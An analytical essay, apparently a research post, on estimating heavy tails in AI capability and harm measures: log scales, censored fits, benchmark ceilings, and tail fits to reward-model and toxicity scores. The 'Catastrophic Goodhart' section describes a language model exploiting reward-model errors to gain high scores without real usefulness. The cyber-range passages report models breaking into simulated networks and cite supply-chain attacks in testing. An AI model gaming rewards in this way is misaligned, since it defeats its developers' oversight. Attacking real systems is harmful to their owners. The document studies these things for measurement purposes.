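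Hours are a good unit for the length of a task, but it's less clear that they measure ability. METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that update added about 7, more than all previous progress. On a logarithmic scale it added 1.3 doublings, which seems a more sensible description of a version update.

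Human completion times are another reason to use a logarithmic scale. They are roughly lognormal, and a more skilled person tends to be faster by some factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes. If the time a task takes grows exponentially with its difficulty, ability corresponds to the logarithm of hours, and a Pareto tail in hours is an exponential tail in ability. For example, if each extra point of ability doubles the length of task a system can complete, and only a quarter of the systems that reach one level also reach the next, then task length has a tail index of 0.5 and ability has a tail index of 0.

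The index in hours also depends on who is timed. If experts do every task ten times as fast as the people METR timed, the index stays the same. But if the experts' advantage grows with difficulty, so that their time rises only as the 0.8 power of the other group's time, the index falls by a fifth.

Percent correct has a true zero, but its ratios describe a particular set of tasks. An improvement from 98% to 99% looks tiny, although it halves the number of failures. Someone who wants to leave a system unattended may care more about tasks per failure, which doubles from 50 to 100. Switching from percent correct to tasks per failure corresponds to moving from the last column of the table above to the first, and it turns a tail with an endpoint into a heavy tail.

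Fitted ability scores are even harder to interpret. They often come from a logistic model, in which a system with ability θ solves a task of difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − θ)). Substituting w = e^θ and v = e^d gives w/(w + v), which makes the same predictions, but if θ has an exponential tail, w has a Pareto tail. Doubling w doubles the odds of success on every task, but those are odds on test questions, and a differently shaped curve might fit the results about as well but space the systems differently. Combined indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index have the same weakness, as does the log-odds transform that Zhou applied to toxicity scores.

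All this supports the general objection that AI capability has no natural axis. Each measure records something related to capability, and its ranking is right as long as that relationship preserves order. A tail index requires much more, because a transformation can preserve the order of every case and still change the index to almost anything. Temperature had a similar problem when the size of a degree varied between thermometers, until physics supplied an absolute scale. Nobody has done this for capability. The objection is strong against a tail index for "capability" in general, but much weaker against one for a specific quantity, such as the number of machines an agent breaks into, because the unit is part of the question.

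Even a good unit doesn't guarantee a Pareto tail. Task lengths in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from real projects, look roughly lognormal. Any power of a lognormal is also lognormal, so its true index stays at zero. But squaring the values of the lognormal that earlier gave a censored estimate of 0.51 would double the estimate to 1.02. The distribution of task lengths also partly reflects which tasks a benchmark's developers chose.

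### Severity levels

Deaths and financial losses are better candidates for a Pareto tail than most capability scores, but many harm scales convert them into levels. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The top level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses and has no upper limit. The level below it covers 100 to 1 million deaths, a factor of about 10,000. In money, it covers $100 million to $10 billion, a factor of only 100, or 1,000 if it is extended to $100 billion, where the top level starts.

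If the deaths and dollars at each edge were equally severe, deaths would grow as dollars raised to a power between 4/3 and 2. The same events would then have a tail index 1.3 to 2 times as large in deaths as in dollars. Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors may not be equivalent. They suggest, for instance, that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

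The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause harm at the top level within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. This estimate covers how likely harm is to reach that level, but not how the probability is divided between 1 million deaths and 1 billion.

### Is there a theoretical reason to expect heavy-tailed harm?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control the worst cases. Its evidence is that the largest incidents are getting larger. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false claims in AI search results that had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

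A rising record loss is weak evidence of a heavy tail, however, because more incidents tend to produce a larger maximum even if the distribution of losses never changes. Each doubling in the number of incidents raises the typical maximum by 41% under a Pareto tail with γ = 0.5, and by 0.69 times the mean loss under an exponential distribution. Trout and colleagues report an index of AI incidents that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, although incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% because use grew much faster.

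With so few data, modellers often choose the tail's shape instead of estimating it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) model total catastrophic losses as a random number of events, each with a random severity. In their simplest case, severity follows an exponential distribution, which has shape parameter 0. They add that nobody can specify the severity distribution without knowing something about what could go wrong.

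*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) starts with a distribution from a comparable process without AI. With a small probability ε, the model replaces the outcome with a draw from a GPD with a positive shape parameter. The mixture has the same tail index as that GPD, however small ε is. Experts choose both ε and the shape parameter, so the heavy tail is an assumption.

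A second paper, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), attempts to derive the heavy tail from a model of a system governed by a randomly varying parameter, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks. While the parameter is below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above that value, the system jumps to a new state, and the loss is the size of the jump raised to some power p. Perrier concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

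The argument assumes that the parameter has a positive probability density around the critical value and that the jump grows without bound as the parameter approaches that value from above. It also assumes that the jump's size is a power of d, the parameter's distance above the critical value. Perrier allows this power to be negative (d^(−m)) or positive (d^m), with very different consequences.

With d^(−m), the loss is d^(−mp), leaving out constants. The loss exceeds y when d is less than y^(−1/(mp)), and the probability of this is proportional to y^(−1/(mp)) because the density of d is roughly constant near zero. The loss therefore has a Pareto tail with index mp, even if the parameter itself has no heavy tail. Sornette's *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization* describes the same mechanism in many physical systems. It is an odd model of AI harm because losses are largest just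 past the threshold and shrink further beyond it.

With d^m, the loss has a heavy tail only if the parameter already has one. This version applies to Perrier's working example, a "fold", where m = 1/2. The new state is proportional to √d, so it starts at zero and grows steadily, which contradicts the assumption of an infinite jump at the threshold. A loss above y requires d to be greater than y^(1/(mp)). If p = 2, the loss is proportional to d, so it is exponential if d is exponential, bounded if d is bounded, and Pareto only if d is Pareto.

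If d is uniform between 0 and 1, with m = 1/2 and p = 1, the negative power gives a tail index of 0.5, while the positive power gives a maximum loss of 1.

Perrier also equates the probability of an extreme loss with the probability of crossing the threshold. The two can't be equal in the limit if losses are finite, because the probability of a loss above y falls to zero as y grows, while the probability of crossing stays the same. The advice to keep the parameter away from its critical value doesn't depend on this step or on the tail being Pareto.

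Cascades offer a more coherent explanation. In a sandpile, a rolling grain can set others rolling, and the pile steepens until an avalanche flattens it again. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) shows that a positive probability density at the critical slope is enough to produce a power law in avalanche sizes. The density of avalanche sizes falls as 1/S², where S is the size, so the tail index is 1. The AI equivalent would be a failure in one agent that sets off failures in others. Applying the argument to AI would require evidence that networks of agents regularly pass through the point where each failure causes, on average, one more. The number of connected agents would limit the size of the cascade.

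### Limits of the world

Even harms with natural units have upper limits. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) list several in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*: a war can't kill more people than are alive, a firm can't lose more than its capital, and the size of the planet limits environmental damage. A quantity with a finite maximum can't have a Pareto tail in the strict sense, and its mean must be finite. Far below the maximum, though, its distribution can look like a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean.

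Their solution is to stretch the scale. For a harm Y with lower bound L and upper limit H, they calculate

Z = L − H·log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

If L is negligible, a harm of 0.1H becomes 0.105H and a harm of 0.5H becomes 0.69H. Z grows without limit as Y approaches H. They fit a GPD to Z and convert the results back to the original scale.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, with deaths scaled to today's population. They stretched the death counts, which can't exceed the world population, onto an unbounded scale. The estimated shape parameter is 1.59 with or without this step. Because it is above 1, an unbounded fit would imply an infinite mean. After converting back to the bounded scale, they estimate a mean of 37 million deaths for conflicts with more than 145,000, about twice the sample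 mean of 18 million. Raising the assumed world population from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the estimate only to 40 million.

The way the tail approaches the limit matters more. For an exact Pareto tail with index 1.6 above 145,000 deaths and a limit of 7.2 billion, the stretched scale gives a mean of 20 million. Setting every value above the limit equal to the limit gives 22 million, and removing those values and rescaling the rest gives 14 million. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the world's population, so we can't tell from the records which version is right.

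Extreme quantiles are even more sensitive. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, estimate a shape of 1.62 from the 25 or so pandemics with more than 200,000 deaths. Under that fit, with no limit on deaths, one in 1,000 pandemics above this threshold would kill at least 53 billion people, almost seven times the world population. Converting back from the stretched scale reduces that figure to 99.9% of the world population. But the standard error of the shape is 0.52. At the lower end of the 95% interval, with the same scale parameter, the one-in-1,000 death toll is about 120 million.

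A maximum on the recording scale needs a different correction. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, 1 million deaths and 1 billion deaths both count as level 5, so the death toll is right-censored at 1 million. World population, 7.7 billion in the pandemic study, limits the death toll itself. An analyst can use both limits by assigning each level 5 event the probability that its death toll falls between 1 million and 7.7 billion.

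The world's population limits how many people can die, but that limit is so distant that it hardly affects the fit. If deaths above 200,000 follow a Pareto distribution with index 1.6 and no limit, 36.6% of events above that threshold reach 1 million deaths. With the limit, and the remaining probabilities rescaled, 36.5% do. The estimated index would be practically the same, but the mean would be infinite without the limit and finite with it.

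Whether a limit is real or a result of censoring can depend on the question. A bankrupt firm's loss stops at its capital, which is a real limit for its shareholders but a censored value for someone measuring total harm, because the firm's victims bear the rest. Likewise, an agent that breaks into all 20 machines on a test network has done all the damage possible there, but the count is censored if the evaluator wants to know how many machines it could reach on a larger network.

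## Where is the ceiling of an AI benchmark?

To use the censored likelihood, an analyst has to know where the ceiling is and which latent values reached it. The analyst can learn both from an insurance policy limit, but often can't learn either from the published maximum of an AI benchmark, because a flawless system may score 97% and a weaker one may score 100% by luck.

### Measuring saturation without a known maximum

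In their study of 60 language model benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of a known maximum and ask whether the top five models can be told apart. If s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best, they compute

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m),

which is the gap divided by its standard error. The saturation index is e^(−R²). It equals 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap outgrows the noise. Saturation counts as high from 0.7 upwards, which means a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. Of the 29 benchmarks that meet this standard, 14 score 0.9 or more.

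Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of test items so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. For a benchmark with 500 items, where the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%, this gives an index of 0.85, or high saturation. With m = 500, the usual formula for independent items, the index would be 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues report that this change leaves the ranking of the 60 benchmarks nearly intact, but only 18% of them stay in the same one of five saturation bands. Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than their finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

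The index also ignores how far the scores are from 100%. Five models scoring between 30% and 31% on the same benchmark would get an index above 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

The benchmark's age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend is not statistically significant by itself. Larger test sets had lower saturation indices, but some of that effect comes from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, although only four benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

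### Perfect scores on a test with many items

Most benchmark scores are averages over many items, and these averages compress the differences between strong systems well before they reach 100%. A system that fails one task in 50 scores 98% on average, and one that fails one in 500 scores 99.8%, so a tenfold difference in failure rate changes the score by less than two points. On 500 independent tasks, the first system's score has a standard error of 0.6 points, and the system gets a perfect score about four times in 100,000 runs.

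| Tasks per failure | True accuracy | Chance of 500 out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 8% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 99.98% | 90% |

With a sharp ceiling, the last column would jump from 0 to 100% at M. Here it climbs gradually, so a perfect score makes a high latent value likely but doesn't set a minimum. If tasks per failure follow a Pareto distribution, a sharp ceiling that produced the same number of perfect scores would be at about 500 when γ = 1, about 350 when γ = 0.5 and about 225 when γ = 0.25. The ceiling's position therefore depends on the tail index, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

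This blur does little harm by itself. Suppose γ = 0.5, the power law holds over the whole scale, the threshold is a score of 95%, and the analyst records a perfect score as "at least 500 tasks per failure". In a very large sample, the censored estimate of γ is then 0.52. The share of systems with k failures is proportional to k + 1, so only one exceedance in 351 is a perfect score, and its exact treatment hardly matters.

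### Items with faulty answers

Faulty items lower the highest score a system can earn by answering correctly. If the answer key is wrong for 15 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, a system that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A higher score suggests that the system has memorised or guessed some of the faulty answers.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. These problems include leaked test data and ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers. The figure counts benchmarks, so it doesn't show what fraction of items are faulty. Akhtar and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that the automatic tests reject working code in many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail.

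When a benchmark contains faulty items, the best systems' scores cluster below the official maximum. An analyst who looks for scores of 100% finds none, concludes that no scores are censored, and computes the ordinary estimate. In the example with γ = 0.5 and a threshold at 95%, 15 faulty items lower the estimate from 0.52 to 0.15. The faulty items make a flawless system appear to fail one task in 33, and a system that really fails one in 200 appear to fail one in 29.

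If reviewers can identify the 15 items, removing them solves the problem. But an item isn't faulty just because every leading model fails it. Deleting all such items would also remove the hardest valid ones and create a new ceiling just above the best current systems.

### Runs and items that vary together

The table of perfect scores assumes that tasks are independent and that a system's success rate is the same in every run. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek tested the usual binomial model on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. A model that allows extra variation between runs fitted markedly better on both. The ranking of systems barely changed, but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

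Extra variation in its success rate makes a system more likely to reach the maximum by luck. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 90% of the time and gets ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. In one of its alternative models, METR (2026) lets the attempts at a task share a success rate that varies around the predicted one. With the variation METR assumed, the chance of ten successes rises to 48%.

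Dependence between items has a similar effect. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that some items remain correlated even after accounting for the abilities they are supposed to measure. As an extreme example, suppose 500 items come in blocks of five that a system either solves or fails together. A system with 98% accuracy then gets a perfect score in 13% of runs, compared with 0.004% if the items are independent.

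The models on a leaderboard aren't independent. Hardy and colleagues point out that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If 200 exceedances came from 50 families of nearly identical models, the standard error of a tail index of 0.5 would be 0.07, twice that for 200 independent models.

### Setting a lower ceiling

Winsorizing lets an analyst who distrusts the scores near the maximum set a lower ceiling with little loss of precision. With 200 exceedances of a 95% threshold and γ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.035 if no score is censored. It rises to 0.039 with a ceiling at 98%, 0.044 at 97% and 0.059 at 96%.

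The larger problem is that the analyst can check the power law only over a shorter range. Measured in tasks per failure, a 98% ceiling is 2.5 times the threshold, while a 96% ceiling is only 1.25 times the threshold.

Lowering the ceiling works well for scores that just miss the maximum. In the earlier example, 50 of the 200 exceedances are capped at 2u, and the censored estimate is 0.50. If scoring noise makes ten of those 50 land just below 2u, treating the ten as exact barely changes the sum of log excesses but raises the number of uncapped scores from 150 to 160. The estimate then falls to 0.47, and the one-in-1,000 level falls from 32u to about 25u. Lowering the ceiling slightly, so that the ten count as capped, returns the estimate to about 0.50.

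Adjusting the ceiling works less well for large errors. If the ten cases are distributed below 2u like the genuine uncapped scores, the estimate is 0.44, and a small change in the ceiling will recover few of them. If they fail outright and drop below the threshold, the estimate is 0.45, and no ceiling above u can recover them.

A lower ceiling doesn't solve the problem of faulty items either, because they add failures to every system's record, even well below the top. In the example with 15 faulty tasks, moving the ceiling to 96% raises the estimate only from 0.15 to 0.18. The threshold must also be lowered, to a level where 15 extra failures matter less. With a threshold at 50% and a ceiling at 80%, the estimate is 0.46. But the analyst must then assume that one power law describes both systems that fail half of the tasks and systems that almost never fail.

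### Scales that cap each case

Right-censoring better describes scales that cap each case separately, such as severity levels with an open-ended top level. Graders can still put an incident in the wrong level, but there is no averaging to blur the boundary.

Cyber ranges can work the same way. In April 2026, AISI reported results from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The three complete runs are censored at 32, and the other seven must have averaged about 18. Steps are easy to count, but doubling from 8 to 16 may not be the same achievement as doubling from 16 to 32, so a Pareto tail in steps would have no clear meaning.

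Both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. AISI had given this range stronger defences and no planted route in. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in eleven out of eleven, the lower bound is 76%. These bounds describe only how reliably the models break into this one network. They also count only completed runs. If runs were more likely to stop early when a model was doing badly, leaving those runs out would overstate its success rate.

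GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra have identical success rates, but the newer model is more efficient. Constantin reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's.

Other current tests are at or near their maximum. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a perfect score for that model on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers several sets of hacking tasks, the model solved 20 of 22 small, self-contained challenges at least once, but none of the "Elite" challenges in a harder set. The 20 of 22 result partly reflects a lenient scoring rule. A model with a 20% success rate on a challenge has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so "solved at least once" reaches its maximum long before the success rate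 does.

### The longest task in a suite

METR's time horizon has a different kind of ceiling. METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of a task's length, and takes the horizon from the point where that chance is 50%. The curve continues past the longest task, so METR can calculate a horizon of any length, but the longer the horizon, the more the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape. After an expansion in January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours.

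In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours, and attributes the width to the benchmark being nearly saturated. METR found that the estimate depends even on very easy tasks. When it counted the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

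The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts take within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long on average, because the largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. As a check, METR reduced every length above eight hours to exactly eight, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%. This resembles a self-imposed ceiling, but METR treated the shortened lengths as exact. A censored analysis would treat them as "at least eight hours", so some of the drop in horizons may come from the method itself.

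METR bases most task lengths on successful human attempts only. If a person gives up after ten hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, so leaving out failed attempts is much like dropping capped scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, so anyone fitting a tail to different models' horizons could use 16 hours as the ceiling and treat longer estimates as censored. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends well below and well above 16 hours, so it is unclear which side of the ceiling that model belongs on.

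METR has responded by changing the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports new measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models must design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, which puts the models at the bottom of the scale on that task.

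## What have tail fits to language model severity scores found?

Repeated searches, the latest limited to preprints, found no study that fits a censored Pareto tail to AI benchmark scores. They did find theory tested on simulated data, such as that of Necir and colleagues, and studies of how often rare outputs occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reviews several of the rare-output studies, which estimate the probability of a particular failure and so don't need a scale for its severity.

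A few studies fit tails to severity or reward scores, but none corrects for a ceiling. They mainly show that the threshold, scale and sample size can easily make a tail look heavy or light, or create a false difference between models.

### Reward models

The earliest of these fits concerned reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail.

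The core of the proof is a simple calculation. Pick a high reward level t, and suppose the original model exceeds it with a small probability p. A new model that exceeds t with probability 1/t, and otherwise behaves like the original, gains at least about 1 in mean reward. The KL divergence between the two models is roughly

(1/t)·log(1/(t·p)).

Under an exponential tail, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t, so the divergence doesn't vanish. If the tail is any heavier, the divergence can be made as small as we like by choosing a suitable t. At t = 1,000, the divergence is about 0.99 for an exponential tail with mean 1, but only 0.006 for a Pareto tail that starts at 1 with γ = 0.5. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the language model can get a very high score while being no more useful than before.

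"Heavy-tailed" here means having a heavier tail than every exponential distribution. The lognormal is heavy-tailed in this sense even though its tail index is zero, so an estimated index near zero doesn't rule out this failure.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. The rewards for the generated texts looked roughly normally distributed, and their Hill plot never levelled off. For one reward model on random sequences, the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at the higher values, but the overall evidence was ambiguous. They concluded that the rewards were consistent with a light tail. The Hill plots are weak evidence for or against a heavy tail, because the estimate depends on where the scale's zero is, and a reward model that learns from comparisons has no natural zero.

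Later work broadly agrees about ordinary prompts. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising rewards to powers as high as 10. But when they trained a language model with the usual KL penalty to find token sequences that exploit a reward model, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. The tail of scores on ordinary outputs may therefore be a poor guide to the tail for a model trained against the same scorer.

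On a capped scale, "heavy" can also describe a tail in which many answers score close to the maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the word this way. It rescales rewards r to a maximum of 1 and applies the Hill estimator to the gap 1 − r. The resulting index κ is the tail index of 1/(1 − r), which corresponds to a GPD shape of −κ for r, so even the heaviest tails by this measure are bounded in the usual terminology. Across 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each, the estimates ranged from light to heavy in this sense. One answer with a reward of exactly 1 would make the estimate for its prompt infinite.

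### Opposite tails from the same toxicity scores

Zhou asked whether the shape of the tail distinguishes models with the same mean score and the same average over their worst tenth of outputs. Four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text fragments. A classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The table gives the GPD shape parameters on the original scale and after a log-odds transform, which replaces a score s with log(s/(1 − s)).

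| Model | Original scores, 95th percentile | Log-odds, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

The first column suggests tails so heavy that their means are infinite or nearly so, which is impossible for scores that cannot exceed 1. When Zhou raised the threshold for Mistral-Nemo's original scores to the 99th percentile, the shape changed from 1.21 to −1.01, which means the fitted tail has a finite endpoint.

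A simple distribution can produce both results. Most completions have very low scores. In a pilot, Qwen's mean was about 0.003, so the 95th percentile can be far below the maximum. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the log-odds above it have an exponential excess with mean 1. The share of exceedances with a score above s is then

(1/s − 1)/99.

When s is small, this is close to 0.01/s, a Pareto tail with index 1. Near the maximum, the −1 term becomes significant and brings the curve down to zero. In a very large sample, the fitted GPD shape is 0.86 with a threshold of 0.01, −0.65 at 0.5 and −0.95 at 0.9. The shape changes because the fit at 0.01 includes the long power-law stretch, while the fits at 0.5 and 0.9 cover only the approach to the maximum.

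A shape of −1 is a typical result of scores piling up at a ceiling. When the shape is between −1 and 0, the GPD's density falls to zero at its endpoint, so it can't match a pile-up there. At −1 the density is flat. Below −1 it rises without limit at the endpoint, and the likelihood has no maximum. The pile-up therefore pushes the fit towards −1. Zhou argues that if a score has any positive probability of equalling the maximum, the fitted shape moves towards −1 as the threshold approaches the maximum. Detoxify's scores only come close to 1, but the effect is similar. Of Mistral-Nemo's scores above the 99th percentile, 14% were above 0.9 and 9% were above 0.95.

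The Anderson–Darling goodness-of-fit test, which gives extra weight to the ends of a distribution, rejected the GPD for three of the four models at the 95th percentile. It didn't reject the fit for Qwen, even though Qwen's shape of 0.91 was as impossible for the extreme tail as the other models' shapes.

### Log-odds and censoring are different remedies

After the log-odds transform, the GPD passed the test for all four models at the 99th percentile. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light and that the heavy-tailed readings were artefacts of the bounded scale. That conclusion holds for log-odds, which are a different quantity from the original scores. A power law in the odds, s/(1 − s), would also give the log-odds a shape near zero. In the example above, the odds have a Pareto tail with index 1 and the log-odds have a shape of exactly 0.

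A censored fit keeps the original scale but loses some detail near the top. Treating every score above 0.5 in the example as "at least 0.5" gives a censored Pareto estimate of 0.96, while the log-odds fit gives 0 for the same scores. Each result is correct for the quantity it describes. But a toxicity probability can't exceed 1, so extending the censored fit past 1 makes sense only if the score represents a latent severity without that limit.

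The log-odds transform relies more than a censored fit on the classifier correctly ranking completions that score near 1, because it stretches the differences between their scores. Zhou gives three examples that all score between 0.995 and 0.998: a fictional threat of murder, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument. On the log-odds scale, the argument scores 0.8 higher than the rant, the same gap as between scores of 0.50 and 0.69. If the order of such completions is mostly noise, the transform amplifies that noise, while a censored fit treats all three the same, as scores above the ceiling. The transform also can't handle a score of exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds.

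Switching to a scale without a maximum doesn't guarantee a usable tail either. Zhou scored the same completions by their improbability under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The GPD failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at every threshold tested. The highest-scoring completions included computer code, template text and stray end markers, so the tail mixed several kinds of text that were largely unrelated to each other or to harm.

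### How false differences between models arise

Before the main run, Zhou fixed five checks that a comparison between two models has to pass:

- The models have practically the same mean score.
- The averages over their worst tenths are practically the same.
- Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
- The GPD passes the Anderson–Darling test for both.
- Both shape estimates stay stable when the threshold moves.

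If a pair passes, Zhou reports a difference in tail shape only if the two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

Zhou's pilot shows why the third check is needed. It used 2,000 prompts, which left 100 exceedances per condition. When Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of the input, the estimated shape rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and the GPD passed the goodness-of-fit test each time. Sampling error alone could explain this rise of 0.28, because the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

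Zhou's requirement is about 1,570 exceedances per model when the shape parameter ξ is near zero. It grows with the square of 1 + ξ, reaching about 5,700 when ξ is near 0.9. The full procedure is also stricter than the significance test used to calculate that requirement. In Zhou's simulations, a true difference of 0.10 met the two final criteria less than half the time, even with 3,000 exceedances, because about half of the estimates fell below the required 0.10 by chance. A true difference of 0.15 passed 79% of the time with 1,000 exceedances and 90% with 1,500.

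The choice of threshold produced another false positive. Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the log-odds scale at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, the difference between Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B was 0.139 and passed every check except the one for stability. No pair passed at any other threshold. An analyst who had tried only the 97th percentile, or reported only the best result, could have published this difference as a finding.

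The stability check is rather noisy. Its tolerance is 0.05 for a move of two percentile points either way, but moving from the 97th to the 99th percentile cuts the number of exceedances from 900 to 300, and the shape estimate typically changes by about 0.047 through chance alone. Even if the GPD were exactly right for both models, the check would reject about half of all pairs at this threshold. Zhou says that Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 in both directions, but the published values at the 97th and 99th percentiles are 0.008 and −0.004, so the rejection must depend on the estimate at the 95th percentile.

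Zhou chose the 99th percentile as the threshold for the final comparison after seeing the data. That leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the minimum of 500 set in advance. It also rules out the stability check, which needs a threshold two percentile points higher. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had similar enough means and worst tenths to be compared. Their shape parameters differed by 0.095, with a standard error of about 0.08. Getting 1,570 exceedances at this threshold would take 157,000 prompts per model.

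Zhou reads the result as a failure to detect a difference of 0.10 or more in the one pair available, so the study doesn't show that the models have equally heavy tails. Zhou also points out that no difference in real data has ever passed the checks. The simulations show that the final criteria can detect a true difference in the easy case, where the GPD is exactly right. The study covers one set of prompts and two scoring methods, neither of which produced a confirmed difference.

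### Severity slopes for 21 models

A study published the same year reaches a much more positive conclusion about severity. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, gave 21 open models 10,000 factual questions. Other language models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication, such as an invented court case) in steps of half a point. Wang borrowed the analysis from seismology, where the number of earthquakes falls by a roughly constant factor with each step in magnitude:

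log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m.

Here N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher. A smaller slope b means severe errors make up a larger share of the total.

This formula describes an exponential tail, so its GPD shape is zero whatever the slope. It implies a Pareto tail for harm only if the severity score is a logarithm of harm, as earthquake magnitude is of earthquake size. The tail index then depends on how much each extra point multiplies harm, which the grading scale doesn't specify. With a slope of 0.9, the index would be 1.1 if each point meant ten times as much harm, and 0.33 if each point doubled it.

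Wang acknowledges that a scale with eight positive levels can't support claims about the extreme tail, and uses "heavy-tailed" to mean declining more slowly than an exponential over those levels. By a standard criterion for comparing fits, 17 of the 21 models met this definition. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of them.

In the main result, which uses human ratings, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. With language-model grades, the count was 31. In Wang's clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions wrong, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12.

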